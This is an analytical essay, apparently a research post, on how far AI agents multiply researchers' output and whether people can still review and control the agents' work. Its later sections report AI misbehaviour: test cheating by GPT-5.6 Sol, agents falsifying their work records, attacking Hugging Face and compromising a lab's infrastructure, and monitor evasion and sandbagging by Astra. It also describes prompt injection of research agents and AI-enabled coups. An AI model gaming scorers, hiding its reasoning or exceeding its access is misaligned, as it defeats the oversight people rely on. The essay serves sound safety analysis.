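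According to *The Rustification of Bun*, a forum post that quotes him, Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would take a small team a full year. If a small team means three to five engineers, that is 750 to 1,250 person-days, so he did the work of roughly 70 to 110 people for those 11 days. He reached the multiple Anthropic predicts for human-directed automation with a model that already existed.

Anthropic also reports that individual developers migrated ten packages, of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines each, within a month. In April, Claude made 800 fixes that an engineer estimated at four years of work. If the fixes took the whole month, Claude did about 48 times as much work as one person would have done in that time.

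All these baselines are estimates, mostly by people who were pleased with the result, and nobody did the work by hand for comparison. Translating a program such as Bun is also an unusually well-specified task. The program's purpose is already decided, the old version defines what the new one should do in every situation, and the tests immediately show where the new one fails.

### What the agents would cost

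The translation cost about $165,000 at the prices outside customers pay, or $33,000 to $55,000 for each year of human work it replaced. At that price, giving an employee the equivalent of 100 workers would cost $3.3 million to $5.5 million a year. Here is how that compares with what people spend now:

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Agents for the median OpenAI researcher | More than $150,000 |
| Personnel costs per Anthropic employee | At least $1.2 million |
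| Agents for an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile | More than $1.75 million |
| Equivalent of 100 workers, at the price of the Bun translation | $3.3 million to $5.5 million |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports personnel costs of $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026. I divided this by the 5,300 people employed in September, which gives a minimum cost per person because the company was smaller earlier in the year. The total may include stock awards, so it could be well above what employees receive in cash.

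The heaviest users at OpenAI are therefore already spending a third to a half of what the hundredfold claim would require, but the typical researcher spends far less. Fortune attributes the gap to a few people being comfortable running many agents while most use them more hesitantly. If so, the gap might close with practice.

A company could afford to try this. A firm of 100 people would pay $330 million to $550 million a year for its agents, while 10,000 employees at $200,000 each would cost $2 billion a year.

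Anthropic may already be using agents on this scale. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports figures from the company's stock-market filing. In April 2026, the value of Anthropic's own Claude use, at customer prices, exceeded its personnel costs (excluding stock awards) for the first time. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold from January to September, doubling about every month. If the growth was steady, it was probably more than 20 times personnel costs by September, even after allowing for new hires. For an employee who costs $200,000 a year in cash, that would be $4 million of Claude use a year, enough to buy 70 to 120 years of work at the price of the Bun translation.

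Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Some of this usage went to generating training data and running evaluations, which shouldn't count as extra staff, and the growth may have been less steady than I assumed. Still, it seems a company can pay for the equivalent of 100 workers per employee without getting close to 100 times the progress.

### Why large projects resist division

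Steve Newman, a software engineer who has worked on both small and very large projects, offers one explanation in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. In 2005 he and two friends spent four months, or one person-year in total, building Writely, which later became Google Docs. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fixed problems as they came up.

In 2011 Newman founded Scalyr, which built a system for searching the enormous logs that web applications produce. Building it took dozens of engineers ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. The system ran on thousands of servers, too many for engineers to fix faults one at a time, so they had to find patterns and make single changes that removed a whole category of faults. After losing its largest customer, Scalyr took months of discussion to decide that its real advantage was processing a lot of data quickly and cheaply,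 which had been a minor detail of the original product. It then spent years rebuilding around that advantage. Newman thinks the habits that worked for Writely would often have been harmful at Scalyr.

He also argues that people learn from each task they do. An engineer who fixes one part of a system may learn a trick for testing it, or come away with a small doubt about the overall design. After twenty such doubts, she may rethink the design. If an agent does the task and then forgets it, what it learned is lost.

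Newman concluded that AI will not have automated software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years, or about 200,000 hours of work. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, starting from the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, AI would reach that point around autumn 2030. He warned against taking such extrapolations too seriously, since they all depend on one graph.

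Under human-directed automation, people rather than AI would lead such a project, which answers part of Newman's objection but makes the rest more pressing. In an organisation of 10,000 people, each person understands what they have been working on. If 100 people directed the same work, they would have to make the large decisions with far less first-hand knowledge of the details. Agents could write down what they learn, and better memory would help. But someone would still have to notice when twenty small remarks in different reports add up to a reason to start again, and the agents in the two rejected research projects were bad at this sort of decision.

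A reader with experience of language-model research told Newman that such research is easier to divide than software engineering. In the reader's experience, the average project lasts three or four months and even major ones rarely last more than nine. If that is typical, a laboratory could give agents many separate projects without any agent needing to understand the whole. Putting the results together is harder. Newman quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who says that training steps once managed by one or two people now involve whole teams, all trying to get their work into the few models a company releases each year.

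### Fewer people to coordinate

Small companies also avoid coordination work that large ones can't. A group of 100 people has 4,950 possible pairs who might need to communicate, and a group of 10,000 has nearly 50 million. Large organisations deal with this through hierarchy, which is slow. If every manager has ten subordinates, 100 workers need two levels of management above them and 10,000 need four. The share of managers is about the same, but a question that has to go to the top passes through twice as many people in the larger company.

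Agents can also save people from asking each other for help. One employee quoted by Anthropic said colleagues there used to rely on each other for small favours, such as help getting a colleague's script to run, but now ask Claude. This is faster and leaves nobody owing a favour, but the employee regretted the change because the favours had kept colleagues aware of one another. That awareness presumably helps a company notice when two teams are solving the same problem.

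The formula already includes these savings on coordination. An exponent of 0.7 instead of 1 means that large organisations waste a great deal of effort, so 100 people would need to be only 25 times as fast, rather than 100 times, to match 10,000. Adding a separate saving on coordination would count it twice. The savings also shrink if the agents have to coordinate with each other, as Sumner's did when 64 of them were changing one program.

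### Headcount and revenue

Anthropic's own growth is one possible test of its claim. Its revenue per employee over 12 months rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million, and Rai reports that the company attributes this partly to employees using several agents for work that would traditionally need a larger team. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, its headcount grew more than fivefold and its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold, so quarterly revenue per employee rose up to 17-fold.

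This is poor evidence about how much work each person does. Anthropic mostly charges customers for the tokens they use, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* identifies computing power as its biggest expense. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.29 billion and made an operating loss of $693 million, so its costs were about $17 billion. Personnel made up less than a fifth of those costs. Much of the revenue pays for chips and data centres, and the people who build and run those mostly work for other companies. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion.

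Demand can also raise revenue without any change in how people work. According to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before, and selling nine times as many tokens to the same customer doesn't take nine times as much staff time. Epoch AI cautions that revenue per employee depends heavily on the industry and is often far higher at financial companies than at labour-intensive ones. Small companies could also be valuable before AI agents existed. WhatsApp had about 55 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014.

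If agents make each employee more productive, hiring another one can become more attractive, as long as there is enough useful work to direct. Anthropic's hiring is therefore compatible with believing its own claim, though people sometimes take it as a sign that the company doesn't.

An online survey by the consultancy McKinsey gives a broader but shallower view, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026 (IDM, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Only 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier.

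So far, large companies have adopted agents before small ones, although we might expect the opposite if agents let small companies do the work of large ones. However, the survey's "smaller" group includes companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, so it could easily miss a few start-ups with 20 employees and thousands of agents.

### How much of the work would have to resemble a translation

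The evidence supports very different multiples for different kinds of work:

| Multiple per person | Kind of work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Releasing software to the public | Comparison of more than 100,000 developers |
| 1.5 to 2 | Everyday changes at a software company | 28 months of records from one company |
| 4 to 12 | AI research and engineering | Anthropic employees' own estimates |
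| About 50 to 110 | Large routine jobs whose results software can check | A few projects, with estimated baselines |
| 1,000 | None | None |

How much faster a company works overall depends on how much of its work agents speed up greatly and how much they speed up only a little. Suppose agents make some of the work 100 times as fast, as in the Bun translation, and the rest twice as fast. For the company to work 10 times as fast overall, the first kind would have to make up about 82% of its work, measured by the time the work took before agents. To work 50 times as fast, it would need 98%.

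A firm that specialises in translating old programs might get that much work from 100 people, and agents could make the results of more kinds of work checkable by writing tests for them. Much of what large organisations do would be harder to check this way. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind primer for managers, Gonzalez (2026) expects start-ups to take on problems that used to require large institutions, but only once AI can match people at most cognitive tasks. His example of a request that no agent could fully carry out in early 2026 is to find new suppliers for a company's raw materials that would cut its carbon footprint by 25% without raising its costs. An agent would have to negotiate with those suppliers, and it couldn't use a test suite to check whether it got a good deal.

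## Whether people can judge results they did not produce

The manager who asked for new suppliers would similarly have to decide whether the agent had found a good deal, even though she took no part in the negotiations. Researchers who direct agents are often in the same position. Human-directed automation requires them to judge results, and if they approve work without being able to tell good results from bad ones, the agents are in practice judging their own work.

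### A reviewer with eight times the work

Suppose a reviewer can properly check 20 changes to a company's code in an eight-hour day, at 24 minutes each. Her colleagues start using agents and now send her 160 a day. Eight of the 160 contain a serious fault, and she finds every fault in the changes she checks properly. (The numbers are invented, but Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in merged code for the second quarter of 2026.)

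| What she does | Faults caught per day | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Checks 20 and leaves the rest waiting | 1 | The queue grows by 140 changes a day |
| Checks 20 at random and approves the rest | 1 | Seven faults a day get through |
| Skims all 160 | Unknown | She has three minutes for each |
| Checks the 20 that an AI reviewer finds most suspicious, which include six of the faulty ones | 6 | Two faults a day get through, in changes that no person has read |
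| Accepts only 20 changes a day | 1 | Her colleagues lose seven eighths of what their agents produce |

She can't leave changes waiting for long, because after one week the queue would take her 35 days to clear. She can use random checks to estimate how good the agents' work is on average. In 20 working days she would find about 20 faults, enough to notice if the fault rate doubled. But a single disastrous change would have a seven-in-eight chance of getting through.

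Letting an AI reviewer choose which changes she checks looks best in the table, but she never sees the faults it misses, so she can't learn what they look like. Each day, she could check four random changes it didn't choose in place of four suspicious ones. She would then come across a missed fault about once every three and a half weeks.

The last option is to produce less. *The Final Bottleneck*, a software developer's essay, gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from people it trusts. A volunteer project can work this way, but an AI company would lose most of the speed it adopted agents to gain.

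Reviewing research results causes the same strain, but the reviewer usually reads a report instead of code. *Building AI Research Fleets*, an essay from early 2025, predicted that every researcher would become a kind of middle manager who receives updates from AI project leads. The researcher in the earlier example caught an unfair comparison because the agents' report described how they had tuned each method. If a shorter report had left that out, she would probably have believed the three-point gain.

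### How companies have handled the extra work

The software company that asked its engineers to double their output is a real example of a choice among these options. A study by He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests there grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

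If those shares cover the same months as the growth in volume, about nine times as many pull requests a month went without any human review. The number that received a written comment still rose by about two thirds, so people were not doing less, but they could not keep up with the volume. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

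This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and AI-written changes did not seem to need more follow-up repairs. He and his colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Developers also reverse a faulty change only if someone notices the fault, which may be less likely when fewer people have read the code.

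Reviewing AI-written code doesn't seem to be quicker, either. At this company, AI-written code took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of human review. He and colleagues, however, found no such difference.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review, and 59% of the rest were reviewed only by AI systems. Much of this lack of human review reflects which projects the pull requests went to. In projects that received pull requests from both people and AI, a human reviewer took part in about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones.

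The reviewers did different work, however. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes in those projects were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on changes that people had written. People also reviewed without AI much less often. Counting every human comment as oversight would hide these differences.

### The third that Claude would have caught

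At Anthropic, Claude now reads every proposed change before anyone can merge it. Anthropic tested this automated review on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

Catching a third is a good result, because these bugs had already got past some very capable engineers. But it does not show that Claude could replace those engineers as reviewers, because the test left out the bugs they caught before any incident. Anthropic also does not say how many false alarms Claude would have raised, which matters because someone has to deal with them.

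Stopping a third of incidents would also not offset the growth in code. If engineers merge eight times as much code, with the same number of faults per line and equally good human checking, the company would have 5.3 times as many incidents even with the filter. Better code or a better filter could prevent this, and Anthropic expects Claude's code to become better than its engineers' code within the year.

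The team behind Claude Code told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that review is now its main constraint. The team plotted the number of reviewing agents against the number of bugs they found, and chose the most thorough setting because the extra cost was small.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that if people have to approve everything agents write, the queue will grow as the agents improve, until review becomes a rushed formality. The paper proposes that an independent agent review each change and call in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change exceeds an agreed level of risk.

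The warning about formalities fits what happened at the software company. The proposed remedy works only if the agent is uncertain when it is wrong, because a person would never see a confident mistake in a change that looks harmless.

### When the score is wrong

Most of these faults are honest mistakes. Agents can also produce good-looking results by satisfying the scorer instead of the goal. Training can encourage this, since reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well.

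In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

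| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its best competitor. Someone who saw only the raw scores could have overestimated the model's time horizon by a factor of at least 24, and METR could correct only for the cheating it detected.

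A month later the same problem caused real damage when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer.

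The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. The investigators found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the records they evaluated. This is particularly bad for human review, because a person who doubts an agent's summary would normally check the record.

There were over a thousand of these records, all extremely long, so the three investigators had to delegate much of the reading to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". This meant using agents to investigate other agents that had tried to deceive their scorer. The investigators checked what they could and disclosed the problem, and it is hard to see what else they could have done with that much text.

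### Reading the model's reasoning

The investigators had some insight into motives because they could read the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Developers can have automated monitors read this text, where models sometimes openly state plans to cheat that would be hard to recognise from the finished work. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

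OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the company's next flagship model, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

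These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That reduction is reassuring only if the monitors catch misbehaviour about equally well in both models. If they catch 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that the two models misbehave equally often. Nothing OpenAI published suggests a difference that large, but the two findings make each other harder to interpret.

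When METR tested Sol, it found the model's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It added that outsiders can't determine whether this has happened by testing a model before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

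The way developers build models could also make monitoring harder. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same network layers several times, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything down. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until people can't read a model's reasoning at all.

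### AI systems as judges

Much of the evidence in earlier sections relied on AI judges. These judges are most useful when a fault is visible in the material they receive. Duma and colleagues cite research in which automated reviewers handled simple changes more reliably than changes that require a broad understanding of the code. An AI judge can also apply the same standard to thousands of cases, so it is often better at comparing two models than at assessing how good either one is.

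The main danger is that a judge can share the errors of the system it judges. In the example of the 160 changes, the AI reviewer missed two faults a day. A second reviewer with unrelated weaknesses might miss a quarter of those, which would leave one every two days. A second or even a tenth copy of the same model might miss both. If a company keeps adding copies until they stop finding new bugs, there may still be bugs that the model cannot detect.

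A laboratory can check a judge by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the judge's verdicts. However, the rate of agreement alone can be misleading. In the example, 95% of the changes are sound, so a judge that approved everything would agree with a perfect human rater 95% of the time. The sample therefore needs enough bad work, which the laboratory may have to plant. Anthropic did a similar check for its next-step test, using moments when the researcher had already chosen well.

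The laboratory would have to repeat the check for each new model, because new models make new kinds of mistakes. The check also works only when the human raters are right. If a fault is too subtle for them, they and the judge will agree that the work is fine.

People may hand checking over to AI even when they could do it themselves. Kwa discloses that Claude checked the mathematics in his note on researcher uplift and that no second person did. The derivation is short, and a colleague could probably have checked it. His disclosure at least lets readers decide how far to trust the result, which they couldn't do if he had written only that the mathematics had been checked.

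### Whether staff still understand the work

A reviewer needs to know the system well enough to see that something is wrong, and people usually get that knowledge by building the system. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". O'Reilly reports that a member of the Claude Code team learned of a change only because her Claude found that a colleague's Claude had already made it.

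These are anecdotes, and there is not much better evidence. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to evaluate and debug its output, but they did not measure skill themselves. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble building on code written with AI than on other code. That is encouraging about the code, but it doesn't show what happens to people who stop writing code themselves.

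Colleagues used to learn about each other's work by reviewing it. Approval without comment probably spreads little of that knowledge. *The End of Code Review* replies that agents can write explanations and up-to-date documentation whenever someone wants them, and that these would be more reliable than a busy colleague's remarks. This would help someone who knows what to ask, but it would be much less useful to someone who doesn't suspect a problem.

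The loss of judgment may take years to appear, because today's senior researchers learned their trade before agents carried out the work and can still draw on that experience. Their successors may have directed agents from their first day at work. According to evidence cited by He and colleagues, it is still mostly experienced developers who can check AI output. Nobody yet knows whether people can gain that experience just by reviewing.

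### Where checking is easy

Optimists reply that checking is often much easier than producing. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but anyone can multiply them to check the answer. People also rely on plenty of work they never inspect. Programmers write in languages that software called a compiler translates into instructions for the chip, which almost nobody reads. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) mentions such languages as an example of automation that lets people build more complex systems that still behave roughly as intended.

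A compiler has an exact definition of a correct translation, but a request to an agent usually leaves a lot unspecified. A commenter on *Building AI Research Fleets* suggested that people supply some of the missing precision by writing the specifications and tests while models write the code. This worked well for the translation of Bun, whose tests already existed. Formal proofs go further, because a small program can verify every step of a proof that no person has time to read.

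Agents are also easier to watch than employees. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave extensive logs and that companies can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. Agents that take over routine work could leave researchers more time for checking, and AI tools could help them do it. Chan and colleagues present these as possibilities, alongside opposite ones, such as a company using the free time to develop models faster.

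How far the optimistic reply holds depends on the research question:

| Result to judge | Cheap check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A faster version of existing code | Run the tests and time it | Cases the tests don't cover |
| A mathematical proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| A training method that raises a score on small models | Repeat it on new problems | Whether it works in a large model |
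| An explanation of why a model behaves as it does | Test a prediction that follows from it | Whether a different explanation predicts the same |
| A claim that a model will not misbehave | None that settles it | Behaviour outside the tests |
| A choice of research direction | None | Nearly everything, perhaps for years |

Much of the work that makes models more capable belongs in the first and third rows, so people could probably supervise much of it by building good tests. They would still have to keep the tests secret from the agents and replace them when agents find loopholes. Work on whether models are safe falls more often in the fourth and fifth rows. An agent's report there may be convincing, but the reader has no quick way to check whether it is true.

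When reviewers can't easily check a result, they tend to rely on trust in its author. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, most respondents said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones. They paid more attention to the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and looked for believable evidence of testing and someone who would answer for the change. An expert's name is weaker evidence that a change is sound if the expert hasn't read it.

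### Nominal and effective control

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. Both parts are necessary, which helps to distinguish two common meanings of "human control". People have *nominal* control over a kind of decision if they have the authority to refuse it. They have *effective* control if they would probably notice a bad decision before it did serious harm, and could still stop it.

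The reviewer who receives 160 changes has nominal control over all of them, because nobody can merge one without her approval. If she checks 20 at random, she has effective control over those 20. The AI reviewer's help extends that control to most of the faults the AI can recognise, but to almost none of the others. She may also have effective control over a harmless-looking fault that takes months to cause damage, but not over one that causes it overnight.

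Faster work by AI agents can weaken human control even if nobody changes the rules. Suppose a research lead meets her team every Monday and stops any project that has gone wrong. A bad project used to waste at most a week of work. If agents work 50 times as fast, it can waste almost a year's worth before the next meeting, and the agents may have built several other projects on its results.

OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board for more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The company had the authority to stop them throughout, but presumably nobody who could have stopped them knew what they were doing.

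Outsiders can see nominal control much more easily than effective control. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda, and that laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated. Chan and colleagues propose metrics that would help, including one for how well oversight works in practice. A laboratory could start by planting faults in a few hundred reports written by agents and counting how many of those reports its researchers reject.

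## Dangers while people remain in charge, and proposed safeguards

A laboratory whose researchers caught every planted fault would have excellent control over its agents, but it could still do great harm. Control only means getting agents to do what the people in charge want. Those people might want something harmful, or they might mean well but build dangerous systems faster than anyone can prepare for them.

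### Surveillance and manipulation with a small staff

Governments that spy on their citizens need people to read what they collect. Without AI, a government would need about 104,000 officers working eight-hour days to spend five minutes a day on the messages of each of ten million people. If each officer directed AI agents that did the work of 100 people, it would need about 1,040 officers, and if the agents did the work of 1,000, about 104. Anthropic predicts these multiples for human-directed automation.

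Anthropic's essay names harmful uses of that productivity, including surveillance of whole populations and influence operations that tailor manipulation to each person. A propagandist could have agents read everything a voter has posted, write to her as a like-minded stranger, and adjust later messages based on her responses. Favaro and Clark do not estimate how soon this could happen, or how much more persuasive tailored messages would be than ordinary propaganda.

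The difficulty of checking agents' work may slow a research laboratory, but it offers little protection against repression or propaganda. If 1% of those ten million people oppose the government and agents flag 2% of the rest, 198,000 people come under suspicion by mistake, and a repressive government might punish them anyway. A propagandist loses almost nothing when a message fails. Neither use requires research judgment, so both dangers would remain if AI progress stalled. The government would still need access to the messages and people willing to make arrests, and the propagandist would need a way to reach voters.

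### Fewer people who have to agree

Large staffs also restrain their leaders, since any of the 104,000 officers could refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. AI companies could lose a similar restraint. Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities, with few checks inside or outside the company.

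Suppose an executive wants to train a model that secretly favours him. If he needs the help of 100 people and each has a 5% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one of them does is 99.4%. If five people and their AI agents can do the work, that chance falls to 23%, and he can lower it further by picking the five most loyal people.

Similar reasoning applies to governments. Chan and colleagues cite *AI-enabled coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups normally depend on many soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that check if the systems obeyed a single leader, had been secretly trained to be loyal to him, or were far better than the AI available to anyone outside his group.

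A plotter would have to trust his AI systems, however, and few people would be left who could restrain them. If the systems had goals of their own, they might keep the power they seized for him. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but it makes an attempted coup even more dangerous for everyone else. A coup would be much harder if the army, rival companies and the public had AI systems about as good as the plotter's.

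Headcount is a poor guide to this danger, because a company of 5,000 people may need only five of them for a particular project. AI companies are not shrinking so far. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold in under two years, and Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is nearly complete.

### Capabilities that arrive before anyone has assessed them

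Testing a new model for dangerous abilities and preparing for the results both take time. If research becomes twice as fast but testing doesn't, a laboratory makes twice as much progress during a two-month assessment as it used to. Each decision also matters more, because the next model may be a much larger improvement over the last.

Who gets an AI capability first, and how long before others get it, can determine whether it does more good or harm. For example, in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, defenders now struggle to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Defenders benefit only after they fix a flaw, but an attacker with a similar model could exploit it immediately.

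Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This could happen without the people directing the agents intending it, just as OpenAI presumably did not intend the attack on Hugging Face.

Institutions outside the laboratories may adapt even more slowly. Chan and colleagues note that AI could displace workers faster than they can retrain, and that governments in a hurry could adopt restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. They add that speed could also help, for example by getting policymakers' attention or bringing better forecasting tools sooner.

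### Models that only their developers can use

A laboratory can use a new model for months before releasing it. The Rundown AI points out that the laboratory's advantage could compound if the model helps researchers build its successor, and that outsiders who later get access still lack the experience the laboratory's researchers have gained. OpenAI's report on its research makes this more plausible but does not measure the advantage.

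Faster progress widens the gap between internal and public models even if the delay before release stays the same. At Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 points a year on its capabilities index, a model four months ahead of public models would have been 5 points better. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, it would be almost 10 points better. Outside researchers would be studying weaker systems than the ones that matter most, and the defenders of banks and power grids would be preparing for less capable attackers than they could face.

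After Amodei's essay appeared, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Slowing down in this way would keep a model away from criminals, but it would also leave the developer with exclusive use of it, which is one of the conditions that would make a seizure of power easier.

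Rules that apply only to released models would not cover this danger. California's frontier AI law goes further by requiring large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. These descriptions help regulators somewhat, but they don't show how far ahead the internal models are.

### Agents with an insider's access

Research agents are valuable targets for attackers because they need access to a laboratory's code, data and models. Sarma and colleagues think this is already a security problem, and warn that an attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence future AI systems.

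An attacker might hide instructions in a document that the agent will read. The agent then alters some training data or weakens a test, and a busy reviewer approves the change. The next model learns the flaw and writes code for the model after it. A human spy could do the same, but a company's employees have different weaknesses. Many of its agents run the same model, so an attack that works on one of Anthropic's 30,000 agents might work on thousands.

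Agents can also misuse their access without an attacker. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

### Whether safety research would keep up

The same agents could do a great deal of good. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper, protect critical infrastructure and help solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intentions and values. OpenAI also notes that an automated AI researcher can be an automated safety researcher. According to Fortune, some people hope this will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear that capabilities will improve much faster.

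OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace. One reason it might not, according to Chan and colleagues, is that safety is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. The earlier experiments, in which Claude agents beat human researchers at well-defined safety problems, show that agents can speed up safety work when its results can be scored, but provide little evidence about other safety work.

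The balance between capability and safety research depends on how a laboratory divides its people and compute, as well as on how much AI speeds up each kind of research. If capability research goes twice as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast, each new model has 25% less safety research behind it. A laboratory could make up for this by giving safety research a third more people and compute, assuming output rises in proportion. Even if both kinds of research doubled in speed, courts, legislatures and long-term tests would have half as much time between models.

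Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might take more risks if safety research appeared to be going well.

### Measures of automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. The table groups related ones together.

| What to track | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks, alone and compared with people or mixed teams | How much work AI could take over, and whether it is better at capability research than safety research | Benchmarks omit much of real research |
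| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Faster progress | Does not identify the cause |
| Staff surveys | Whether safety teams gain as much as other teams | People misjudge their own speed |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift towards directing and checking agents | Time spent does not show quality |
| AI's part in major decisions, and the actions agents may take without approval | Direction passing from people to AI | Human approval may be a formality |
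| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Control passing to fewer people | Funding and strategy also change headcount |
| How a company divides its compute, and compute's share of research spending | AI labour replacing human labour | Chip prices and larger training runs also matter |
| Detection of deliberate sabotage in controlled tests | Whether safeguards would catch a hostile agent | Tests may be unrealistic |
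| Tests for misaligned behaviour, and real attempts to subvert research | A growing need for supervision | Models may recognise tests or evade detection |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Whether review is working | Some defects go unnoticed |

The metrics are more useful together than separately. For example, a company would have good reason to worry if agents took part in more of the major decisions while defects in their work increased.

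Most of the proposed metrics measure automation that has already happened, so the warning may come late. The last step to full automation could also look smaller than it is. If people still do 5% of the work, their part limits the overall speed-up to 20-fold. Automating that part raises the automated share only from 95% to 100%, but it also removes the limit.

Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate how much they have automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could receive the most sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company that had automated far more than the others.

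### Inspectors and compulsory reports

Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators would have ongoing access similar to that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

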